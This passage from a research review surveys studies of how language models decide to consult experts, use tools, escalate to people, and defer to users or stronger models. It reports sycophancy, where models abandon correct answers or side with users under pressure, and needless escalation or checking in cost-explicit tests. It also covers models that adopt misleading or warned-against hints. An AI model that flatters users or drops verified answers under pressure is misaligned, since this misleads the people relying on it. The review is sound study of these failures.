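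Models also treated equivalent terms differently. If the expert's accuracy and the penalty for consulting it both rise by 0.15, the average score for consulting stays the same. But on ARC-Challenge, a change of this kind, starting from no penalty, raised the share of questions on which Qwen3-4B asked for help by 7.6 percentage points. Replacing a penalty for waiting with an equal fixed penalty also changed the rate of asking for help.

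You and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the source of these effects inside three of the models. They ran the same question under two sets of terms, copied the activations at one position in the text from one run into the other, and measured how much the model's preference for consulting changed. They tried this at the number giving the cost and at the end of the prompt, just before the model responds. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, copying the activations at either position reproduced the effect of introducing a charge.

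The predicted shift appeared in both directions in 18 of 36 comparisons across models, positions, changes in terms and versions of the prompt. Results from the cost number are more informative than those from the end of the prompt, where activations may already contain the decision. The method shows where the stated cost influences the choice, but not what the activations represent. For example, it doesn't show whether mentioning a cost makes a model less sure of itself.

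### Changing the decision and leaving confidence alone

You et al. corrected most of the models' bad decisions about asking for help without changing their confidence, which suggests that low confidence was not the main cause. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Gemma 4 E4B and SmolLM3-3B on 800 questions under varied terms. Their method, confidence-anchored payoff training (CAPT), measures a model's confidence before training and holds those figures fixed. It then trains the model to maximise the average score they imply, with penalties for changing its answers. They also tried training on the better action as a direct target, and on a graded target that depends on how much better one action is than the other.

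On new questions with similar terms, regret fell from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041, a reduction of 59% to 87% depending on the model and the method. The models' accuracy without help changed by no more than one percentage point, and their calibration error by no more than 0.034. Regret includes points lost by asking too rarely, so not all of the gain came from dropping needless calls.

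More than half of the improvement may come from a better general habit. In one control run, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on targets for different terms from those in the prompt, so it could not learn to respond to the terms. Its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% under CAPT. The control did especially well at high prices, where answering alone is usually best, which suggests it had mainly learned to ask less.

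Training also made the models less consistent. The researchers grouped conditions into threes that had different accuracies and prices but the same average score for consulting, then counted how often a model's three decisions on a question differed. This rose from 5–10% of the time before training to 11–31% after it.

This is less of a setback than it sounds, because a model that always asks is perfectly consistent. The untrained models were close to this, as they rarely switched between answering and asking when the average score for consulting rose from below their confidence to above it. The trained models did switch, but sometimes in response to the wrong features of the terms. SmolLM3-3B's regret also rose by 0.031 to 0.095 points at waiting costs of 0.4 to 0.7, which were above the range it had trained on.

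Another approach is to have an outside program decide when to use the expert's answer. You et al. tested this with eight models on 2,000 trivia questions, using Qwen3-32B as the expert. They collected each model's answer and the expert's answer in advance, so only the choice between them could differ. A program that applied the expected-score rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices did.

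The program did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of the model's confidence on each question. Judging which questions a model would get wrong therefore added nothing here, and the gain came from responding properly to the penalties. That gain is an average over 18 sets of terms, some of which deducted as much as 1.5 points for consulting or for answering alone, so it would probably be smaller with modest penalties. Five of the eight models still asked on more than 5% of questions when asking lost at least half a point, including Gemma 4 E4B, which asked on 90.3%.

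### One sentence of doubt

The models in *Nudgeability* reasoned before they decided, which the main tests by You and colleagues did not allow. The study tested nine open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GLM-Z1 families on 1,000 problems from each of two question sets, StrategyQA and MuSiQue. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and the models could search the web when answering them. On MuSiQue they already had the relevant passages and could call a helper that picked out the best one.

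The researchers let each model reason with the tool available, then cut the text where its reasoning ended. They added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" and let the model continue. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so any difference in how often the model called the tool came from that sentence. The researchers recorded the calls without carrying them out.

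In one example, a Qwen3 model was asked whether Gandhi ever watched the television show *Bonanza*. It worked out that Gandhi died in 1948 and the show began in 1959, so the answer had to be no. After the added sentence of doubt, it called the search tool to confirm the dates.

Their first measure, sensitivity, is the call rate after the sentence of doubt minus the call rate after the sentence of confidence. It was positive in all 18 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 20.6 points. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, which the researchers accessed through outside providers, had sensitivities of 53 to 70 points.

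The second measure, targeting, is how well the changed decisions match the model's ability. A change is well targeted if the model switches to calling the tool on a problem it failed without tools, or to answering alone on a problem it solved without them. Random changes would usually meet this standard less than half the time. For example, if a model can solve 70% of the problems it was going to answer itself, a random switch to the tool is right only 30% of the time. The researchers therefore compared each result with the same number of changes made at random among the problems where those changes were possible.

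The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%, only two points better than chance. The table shows some of the variation.

| Model and question set | Call rate, no added sentence | After confidence | After doubt | Targeting compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 8.5% | 22.3% | +18.8 points |
| Gemma 4 E2B, MuSiQue | 10.0% | 4.5% | 28.7% | −7.9 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B, MuSiQue | 14.8% | 13.4% | 79.9% | −0.4 points |
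| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 80.5% | 57.0% | 95.9% | +1.7 points |
| GLM-Z1-32B, StrategyQA | 88.6% | 85.6% | 92.8% | +2.0 points |

The researchers added the same sentences to every problem, whether or not they were true, so a model that obeyed them completely would score exactly at chance on targeting. The poor targeting shows that most models follow an expression of doubt without checking it against what they can do. It doesn't mean that the models had no information about their own ability, because with no sentence added, they called the tool more often on problems they had failed alone in 17 of the 18 combinations, although the median difference was only 5.6 points.

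It is also unclear whether the added sentence lowers a model's confidence or just makes it act like a doubtful writer. The neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at" usually had little effect, but it cut Qwen3-32B's call rate on StrategyQA by 31.4 points, more than the sentence of confidence did. Wording can evidently change decisions without explicitly mentioning confidence. If RL made a model's written reasoning more hesitant, the model might consult far more often without changing its estimate of its own success rate.

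### Declining a free and perfect expert

Models in the same study also failed to ask for help when they should have. The researchers replaced the ordinary tool with an expert that the prompt described as free and always correct. The best policy was then always to ask, but the nine models still answered 18.9% to 96.2% of problems by themselves. They had earlier failed 11.1% to 45.1% of those problems when working without help.

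Gemma 4 E2B was the worst case. It kept 83.5% of the MuSiQue problems instead of passing them to the perfect expert, and it had failed 45.1% of those without help. Of every 100 problems in the set, it had failed about 49 without help, and it declined the perfect expert's help on about 38 of those 49. Over-confidence could explain some of this. But models called the perfect expert more often than the ordinary tool in only 8 of the 18 combinations, so the quality of the help seems to have mattered little, as in the experiments by You and colleagues.

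The type of problem mattered much more. Qwen3-32B asked the perfect expert for help on about 12% of MuSiQue problems and 81% of StrategyQA problems. The MuSiQue prompts included the relevant passages, which may have made help seem unnecessary. When You and colleagues deducted 0.1 points for waiting, the same model asked on 83.9% of the questions it was most confident about. How often it asks depends heavily on the setting, so a single test can make it seem to ask too often or too rarely.

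### Inferring self-doubt from tool calls

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* gives a different explanation, that models overuse tools because they underestimate their own knowledge. The researchers estimated each model's success rate by having it answer each mathematics problem 1,024 times without tools. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, and across models the number of calls did not fall consistently as the success rate rose.

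The researchers infer under-confidence from these calls without measuring confidence separately, but overestimating the tools or calling them out of habit could explain the calls equally well. On problems where their success rate was below 20%, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no tool calls, which is hard to explain by general self-doubt. The researchers then trained models to prefer solutions with few tool calls, which reduced calls by 82.8% in one 32-billion-parameter model. This training targets the calls directly, so the reduction is not evidence that the model became more confident.

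*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether a model needed a web search, whether it reported needing help and whether it searched. On 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities, Llama 3.2 3B searched every time and Mistral Small 3.1 24B never did. With hindsight, the best policy would have been to search on 57% of requests for Llama and 51% for Mistral. A model that always or never searches cannot be responding to doubts about particular requests.

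Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of their six open-weight models. The classifiers generally predicted the need for a tool more accurately than the models' own reports did. Some bad decisions about calling a tool may therefore come from models failing to use information they already represent.

Models can also be needlessly cautious when their confidence in their own answers is hardly at issue. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model works with unreliable partners and can rely on them, check them, help them or take over. The rules and costs are explicit, so the best action can always be calculated. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner was not worth the cost, six of seven models still bought tests. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have improved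 any later decision even if they had been free.

Correct beliefs did not reliably fix such decisions. In 24 other scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models the exact probabilities that their partners were reliable. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight and made five new ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception among the seven models. It chose the best action 99.0% of the time, averaged across task types, without being given the probabilities. The strongest models may therefore not make the errors that You and colleagues found in small open-weight models.

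## How does deference differ between model families?

Models differ greatly in how readily they defer, but two models from the same family can differ as much as models from different families, and little evidence connects these differences to RL. Comparing the same model before and after RL gives better evidence of its effect. In one case, RL that penalized asking for help cut a small model's calls to a stronger one by almost three quarters. When open models were trained with RL to solve problems without a helper, how often they gave in to a user usually changed by only a few percentage points.

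### Escalating to a person

The most detailed comparison is by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who tested two models each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models hand decisions to a human who is right by definition, so they cannot be escalating because they overrate the human.

The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. In the first of two turns, the model received the case and a simple rule with its accuracy, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It gave one sentence of reasoning and a prediction. In the second turn, it received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

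If a wrong action is *R* times as bad as an escalation, the best accuracy threshold is 1 − 1/*R*, or 75% when *R* is 4. The standard prompt contained nothing about how bad either outcome was, so the researchers could look for the threshold each model applied by default. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different stated accuracies, pooled across all four tasks, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. The last column of the table gives the value of *R* for which this threshold would be best.

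| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none fits |

GPT-5-mini behaves as if a mistake were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad. Neither ratio is wrong, because the prompt didn't specify how bad a mistake is relative to an escalation.

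A threshold above 100% means that the model's fitted escalation rate is still above 50% when the stated accuracy is 100%. Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases at a stated accuracy of 60%, and 60% of cases at a stated accuracy of 100%. Its fitted line would reach 50% at an accuracy of 113%. No value of *R* justifies this, because escalating always carries a penalty and acting on a prediction that is certain to be right carries none. The model might treat the stated accuracy as unreliable, or it might favor leaving loan decisions to a person regardless of accuracy. The exact values above 100% mean little, because they come from extending a straight line past the data, and several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

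Low confidence does not explain these high thresholds. Each model's estimate of its own accuracy, inferred from its escalation rate without the rule, ranged on average from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. Their actual accuracies all averaged between 75% and 80%. Llama 3.3 70B therefore escalates heavily even though its estimate is roughly correct, and Mixtral 8x7B does so even though its estimate is far too high.

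Models overrated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underrated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overrated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments. These estimates are unreliable for any model whose escalation rate barely responds to the stated accuracy, because a small change in the rate then means a large change in the inferred accuracy.

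The default threshold is also easy to change. With *R* at 4, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice in 62.0% of cases when the prompt gave no costs. The rate was 63.9% when the prompt stated the costs and 61.9% when the model reasoned at length without being given them. With both stated costs and long reasoning, it rose to 78.8%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 64.7% to 87.1%.

Supervised fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on responses that copied the accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every task, including film preferences, which were not in its training data. The training corrected the model's threshold but did not teach it how accurate it was. When the researchers left the accuracy out of the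 prompt, the model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. On the two tasks they checked, its choices were then right about 84% of the time, but only 48% to 68% of the time when *R* was 4.

### Choosing among other models

A model that readily escalates to a person may not readily consult a stronger model. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of tasks on which they could use web search, run code or call other models. In a pilot on 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the models were asked to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B handed 73% of cases to GPT-5. When GPT-5 was in charge, it called itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases.

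In the main text, Su and colleagues call GPT-5's tendency self-enhancement bias, a preference for models from its own family, and describe Qwen3-8B as defaulting to the strongest model regardless of cost. The appendix applies the self-enhancement label to Qwen3-8B instead, apparently by mistake. The 98% figure is weak evidence of a family preference. GPT-5 was the strongest model available and GPT-5-mini was cheap, so a model without that preference might have made similar choices.

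The main experiment used three benchmarks and a longer list of helpers. The table gives the average number of calls per task, the score on Humanity's Last Exam and the cost. Orchestrator-8B is Qwen3-8B trained with RL.

| Model in charge | Calls to GPT-5 | Calls to GPT-5-mini | Calls to other models | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 30.6% | 27.6¢ |
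| Qwen3-235B | 6.2 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 32.8% | 29.7¢ |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 19.7% | 19.7¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 34.6% | 52.5¢ |
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 21.2% | 17.8¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 37.1% | 9.2¢ |

Llama 3.3 70B, which often escalated to a person in one study, called GPT-5 only 1.8 times per task in another, compared with 4.8 calls to a copy of itself. The two studies' tasks and prompts differ too much for a strict comparison, but a general tendency to defer easily would not explain both results.

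Qwen3-8B was mostly right to rely on GPT-5. It scored 4.7% with only search and code, and access to other models raised its score by about 26 points. GPT-5's score fell from 35.1% with search and code to 21.2% when it could also delegate. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to its habit of passing work to GPT-5-mini. This is a rare case of a highly capable model losing accuracy by delegating, though it delegated to a weaker model. Its cost per task also fell, from 30.2 to 17.8 cents.

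The RL that produced Orchestrator-8B used GRPO and penalized the use of help. Failed attempts received no reward, while successful ones received more if they were cheaper and faster than other attempts at the same task, or if they used the tools the user preferred. As in *Thinkless*, the penalty applied only to successes. The researchers also varied the available helpers and their prices between training tasks.

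After this training, the model used GPT-5 73% less often, cost a third as much per task, and scored higher on all three benchmarks. Its score on τ²-bench rose from 72.3% to 80.2%. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of training than any contrast between Qwen and GPT, because the model is the same before and after. The scores measure the model and its helpers together, so they don't show whether the model itself got better at solving problems. But the results do show that RL can make a small model much less dependent on a far stronger one when the reward includes the cost.

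### Assigned rank and real ability

A model also has to decide how much weight to give another model's view. Barkett (2026) studied this in a master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Two models separately rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then saw the other's rating and could revise its own. Barkett counted a change of more than 0.01 towards the partner's rating as deference. In some conditions, the prompt described one model as a senior expert whose judgment took precedence and the other as a junior trainee. Each condition had about 500 trials.

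| Pair and assigned rank | GPT-4.1-nano deferred | Its partner deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, partner junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo as junior partner | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo as senior partner | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo as partner, equal rank | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo as partner, no rank given | 75.8% | 75.4% |

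Barkett concludes that real differences in capability affect deference more than assigned rank does. Making one of two identical models junior raised its rate of deference by 15.2 points compared with equal rank. With equal ranks, replacing one of the models with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo raised the partner's rate by 33.8 points. The weaker model still deferred when it was given the senior role.

More frequent disagreement in mixed pairs would explain the numbers at least as well. Two copies of one model probably agree more often to begin with, and a model cannot count as deferring when its partner gives the same rating, so both rates could be higher in mixed pairs without any role for capability. If the models were deferring to ability, the weaker one should have deferred more often, but at equal rank the stronger model deferred to the weaker one almost exactly as often as the reverse. Neither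 model had much chance to judge the other's ability, since it saw only a single number.

The effect of rank on GPT-4.1-nano is more convincing. Calling it the senior expert cut its deference to GPT-3.5-turbo from 75.7% to 37.1%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's deference stayed between 74% and 78% whatever its rank. An earlier version of the prompt, which listed credentials but did not state whose judgment took precedence, had produced little difference between the two roles, so GPT-4.1-nano may simply have been following an instruction about whose view should count. The two models responded differently to rank even though they come from the same developer.

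### Can the differences be traced to reinforcement learning?

Differences between families could be evidence of an effect of RL only if models within a family resembled one another. In the study of escalation to humans, the implicit thresholds of the two Qwen3.5 models differ by 25 points, those of the two GPT-5 models by 38, and those of the two Mistral models by more than 30. The average threshold is about 69% for Qwen3.5 and 72% for GPT-5, compared with over 95% for Llama and Mistral. This may reflect a family pattern, but two models per family are too few to establish one. Size does not explain the differences within pairs, because the larger model has the higher threshold in the Qwen3.5 pair and the lower one in the GPT-5 pair.

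Even a clear difference between model families would not show what caused it. Developers differ in their training text, worked examples, preference data and RL rewards, and most publish little about any of these. A survey of 46 models by You and colleagues found wide variation in asking for help at a guaranteed loss, but for the same reason it does not show why the models differ.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found one hidden cause of this kind in OLMo 3, a family whose developers publish the training data and the weights after each stage. For *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. After SFT, it gave up 12% of its right answers. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of responses to make the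 chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO raised the rate to 32%, and RLVR, the last stage, left it about the same.

The increase came mostly from the choice of models that wrote the responses. For half of the single-turn pairs, OLMo's developers used Qwen3-32B to write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected ones. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%. The researchers found no example in the data of a model wrongly giving in to a user. Someone who compared only the finished models would have seen that OLMo 3 gives in more than some others, and might well have blamed RL.

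Published checkpoints let researchers examine the RL stage by itself. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user, on checkpoints from each training stage of several open models. Two of these models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B (built on a Llama 3.1 base), finish training with RLVR. The table compares each one's checkpoint just before RLVR with its final model.

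| Test | OLMo 3, before RLVR | OLMo 3, after | Tülu 3, before RLVR | Tülu 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when the user objects | 63.8% | 67.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 81.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 87.9% | 86.8% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Only one of the six changes is large. After RLVR, OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinion 11.7 points more often. Part of that rise could come from a change in which responses counted, because the researchers dropped responses that took no clear position, and RLVR tends to make models commit to an answer more often. The test closest to deference measures how often a model drops a right answer, and RLVR raised that rate by 4.1 points in one model and 0.6 in the other.

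The OLMo 3 family also provides something close to a controlled experiment. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes two kinds of OLMo 3 model trained from the same base: Think models, which reason at length, and Instruct models, which answer directly. The two kinds go through SFT and DPO on different data, then the same RL stage.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, inserted a verdict on a moral question into a model's earlier reply. They then measured how much more often the model abandoned that verdict when a user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. From base to final model, this measure fell on the Instruct route and rose on the Think route, by roughly 15 points or less each. A shared RL stage is unlikely to explain changes in opposite directions, unless its effect depends on earlier training. Across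 29 open lineages, the measure typically changed by 11 points from base to final model, rising in some and falling in others.

Huang and Cai also examined which questions each model gave in on. In models that went through SFT and DPO, the checkpoint before RL predicted most of the final pattern. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from that checkpoint removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for the model's behaviour without pressure. Predicting from the base model removed at most 15% in the models they compared this way. The base model was a better predictor for five OLMo 3 models trained with RL directly from the base, removing between 33% and 94% of the error on a similar measure. RL by itself thus seems to keep more of a model's original pattern than the usual sequence of stages does, though it evidently changed a good deal in models at the lower end of that range.

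Other checkpoint studies also suggest that the differences come from training recipes as a whole. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO made the older OLMo 2 more likely to drop right answers after a bare objection, but made Tülu 3 less likely to. Families also differed in how much a professor's wrong claim swayed them, although even the base models gave it more weight than a claim from an unreliable stranger. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested risky choices, which resemble the decision to pay for help, and found that neither DPO nor RL systematically changed OLMo 3's choices. It suggests that SFT is more likely to explain the difference between the Think and Instruct models.

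None of these checkpoint studies let the model consult a stronger one, and a user's objection is different from a stronger model's advice. A direct test would give OLMo 3 the same questions and access to the same stronger model just before and just after RLVR, then compare how often each version calls the stronger model on questions where its own success rate is above the threshold. No published study appears to have done this.

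The nearest substitute is *EdgeWise* (2026), which follows one model through RL while it can delegate steps of a task to a stronger model in the cloud. Right after SFT, the model delegated a large share of steps. That share fell substantially as RL penalized delegation, then rose and settled at around 40%. The researchers attribute the rise to a reward signal for individual tokens, which they think taught the model when delegating is worthwhile. Whatever the cause, RL could appear to reduce or increase delegation in this run, depending on which checkpoints one compares.

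## Do models follow a stronger source when it is wrong?

Models often follow wrong advice, sometimes even when the prompt describes its source as useless or hostile. Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on what the model could have worked out for itself. Models rarely abandon answers they can reach on their own, but they follow wrong advice much more often on problems they cannot solve, where a confident source may be their best guide. The clearest errors occur when a model could have checked the advice but adopted it anyway.

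Most of the sources in these experiments are users, imaginary experts or notes from an earlier stage of the work. Few are stronger models, so the results only partly apply to advice from one.

### When following advice is reasonable

Once advice has arrived, the model has already paid for it, so the fee no longer matters. Suppose a model's own answer to a multiple-choice question is right with probability *p*, the stronger model's is right with probability *a*, and the two disagree. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the odds that the advice is right rather than the model's own answer are

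*a*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *a*)].

This is above 1 whenever *a* is greater than *p*. The model in the earlier example, with a success rate of 0.80, should not consult a stronger model that is right 90% of the time if doing so loses it 0.15 points. But if it gets the advice anyway and the advice contradicts its answer, the odds are 2.25 to 1 that the advice is right, and the model should follow it. Barkett makes the same point about ratings, that disagreement from a more capable model is evidence of a mistake. If the model's success rate were 0.95, the odds would be about 2 to 1 in favor of its own answer. A model that overrates its source, one of the three faults described earlier, might still follow the advice.

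These odds use only averages, so a model that can test the particular answer has better information. For example, if it substitutes a proposed solution into an equation and the two sides differ, it should reject the solution no matter how reliable the source usually is.

### How far a hint moves an answer

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how much a suggested answer influenced three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, they took 800 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and picked one of the four options for each question, whether or not it was right. They then added text such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" In other runs, the text attributed the answer to the user's friend or dog. They let the models reason before answering and sampled 200 or 500 responses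 per question in each condition to see how often the model chose the suggested option.

The effect of a hint is measured in log-odds, which are log[*x*/(1 − *x*)] for an option the model chooses with probability *x*. On average, a hint added roughly the same amount to an option's log-odds whether its starting probability was 10% or 90%. A shift of 2, for instance, multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. An option that starts at 20% has odds of 0.25, which rise to 1.85, a probability of about 65%. The same shift takes an option from 50% to 88%.

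The professor's hint shifted the log-odds by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma, while the dog's hint shifted them by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. With Qwen's average shifts, an option would go from a 20% probability to 92% if the professor backed it and to 73% if the dog did.

Bayes' rule prescribes a constant shift for a source of fixed accuracy. If the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the shift should be log[3*r*/(1 − *r*)]. By this formula, Qwen's shifts correspond to an accuracy of 94% for the professor, which is generous but defensible, and 79% for the dog. In one chain of reasoning, SmolLM3 wrote, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." The models may instead have treated the dog's view as the user's own. The friend's hint had almost exactly the same effect as the dog's, which fits that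 explanation.

Hints swayed models much more on some questions than on others, and these were largely the same questions whoever gave the hint. Across questions, the correlation between the effects of the dog's hints and the friend's hints was 0.78 to 0.89. Guo and colleagues could therefore predict a model's response to one source fairly well from its responses to the other two.

### Sources that the prompt calls unreliable

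In the test with stated accuracies, models did not have to guess how reliable the source was, so too much deference is harder to justify. The prompt described an independent predictor, gave the probability that it was correct, and explained that when wrong it was equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. The table compares the average shift with the one Bayes' rule prescribes, on 200 questions per model.

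| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rule the option out | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |

A predictor with 25% accuracy on four-option questions does no better than chance, yet Qwen chose an answer 85% of the time when the predictor suggested it, up from 49%. This was clearly a mistake, since the prompt contained everything Qwen needed to dismiss the suggestion. Gemma gave a worthless source far too much weight and a 95% accurate one less than half the weight it deserved, because the stated accuracy hardly affected its response. Similarly, You and colleagues found that decisions to ask for help barely depended on how accurate the expert was.

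Telling the models "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)" lowered that option's log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But they did not move away from an option when the source suggesting it was always wrong. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift toward the option fell to 0.44 in both models, which is still enough to raise its probability from 20% to 28%. In another test, the researchers put the hint inside a retrieved document and warned the model not to rely on it. The warning reduced the shift in log-odds by 1 to 2 but left it well above zero.

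Models this small may be unusually easy to sway, and larger ones vary widely. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites a finding by Kumar and Chopra that a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a bare claim that an expert had chosen a wrong option swayed every model more than any other cue tested. The prompt gave no hint that the claim was invented, and the paper accepts that deferring to it was not always irrational.

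*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that wrong endorsements swayed models more as the endorser's stated expertise rose, and could leave them more confident in the wrong answer. The same caution applies here, because one of the reasoning models tested answered about 54% of medical exam questions correctly by itself. A model with that accuracy is usually right to side with a board-certified physician, even though doing so produces wrong answers in an experiment where the physician is wrong.

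### Giving in on problems the model cannot solve

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, separated models that abandon an answer they can reach from models that never had one. They tested eight models with reasoning switched off. After each model answered a question, a scripted user pushed a wrong answer three times, more directly each time.

Some of the questions were logic puzzles, which let the researchers control how hard the user's wrong answer was to refute. Each list of clues had two questions. In the first, a single clue contradicted the user's answer. In the second, the model had to combine at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues to rule that answer out, and the researchers confirmed the number with a constraint solver. The models ended up adopting the user's answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it and in 48.0% when it took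 12 or 16. They did so in 1.3% of conversations about simple facts.

For each model and puzzle, Yang and colleagues checked how often the model's first answer was right in its other 12 conversations about that puzzle. They counted the puzzle as one the model could solve if at least 80% of those answers were right, and as one it could not solve if at most 20% were. On the harder puzzles, models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve (11 of 310) and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not (114 of 321). The researchers call giving in "flipping" when the model could solve the puzzle and "deference" when it could not.

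Deference in this sense is often reasonable. A model that is right less than a fifth of the time loses little by accepting an answer from someone who seems sure. The study cannot show how often deferring would help, because its user was always wrong. The user also offered no proof, and a model with no answer of its own could have said that it could not confirm the suggestion.

The researchers reran two of the models with reasoning at its maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of the harder puzzles at its first attempt, up from 69.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%, up from 24.4%. Neither model adopted a wrong answer in any conversation about puzzles or equations (548 conversations for one model and 648 for the other). Some of Sonnet's replies on the largest problems are missing because they exceeded the length limit. Among conversations about the harder puzzles that were complete in both settings,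 the share in which the model adopted a wrong answer fell by 7.8 percentage points for Sonnet and 12.5 for Luna.

Reasoning apparently helped by letting the models find the answer themselves, so they had no need to defer. It should help less when models lack the knowledge to answer. That may be why *Who Endorsed It?* found that medical endorsements misled reasoning models about as easily as other models.

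### Advice the model could have checked

Models that can recognize a wrong answer may still adopt it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this on 12 open-weight models. In one task, the model judged whether a proposed answer was right. In another, it solved the problem with the same proposed answer in the prompt, credited to a user or a tool. On logic formulas, which can be checked in a single pass through the conditions, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had rejected as judges. They had the ability and the information to refuse, so this is over-reliance on any definition. However, the second task did not ask the models to check the proposed answer, and they may never have done so.

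In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026), models navigated 96 maps that showed the full layout and the rewards. Compared with no advice, misleading advice still lowered Command A's success rate by 18.75 percentage points (18 maps) and GPT-4.1-mini's by 13.54 points (13 maps).

Kawada and Kellis also measured how much weight models give their initial judgment after receiving advice. Under Bayes' rule, a model's initial log-odds between two answers carry over in full and the advice is added to them. In nine models doing arithmetic, only 20% to 65% of the initial log-odds carried over. At 40%, initial odds of 100 to 1 for the right answer shrink to about 6 to 1 before the advice is added. Guo and colleagues found almost no such reduction. Their models reasoned before answering, whereas Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities directly at the point of the answer, which may explain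 the difference.

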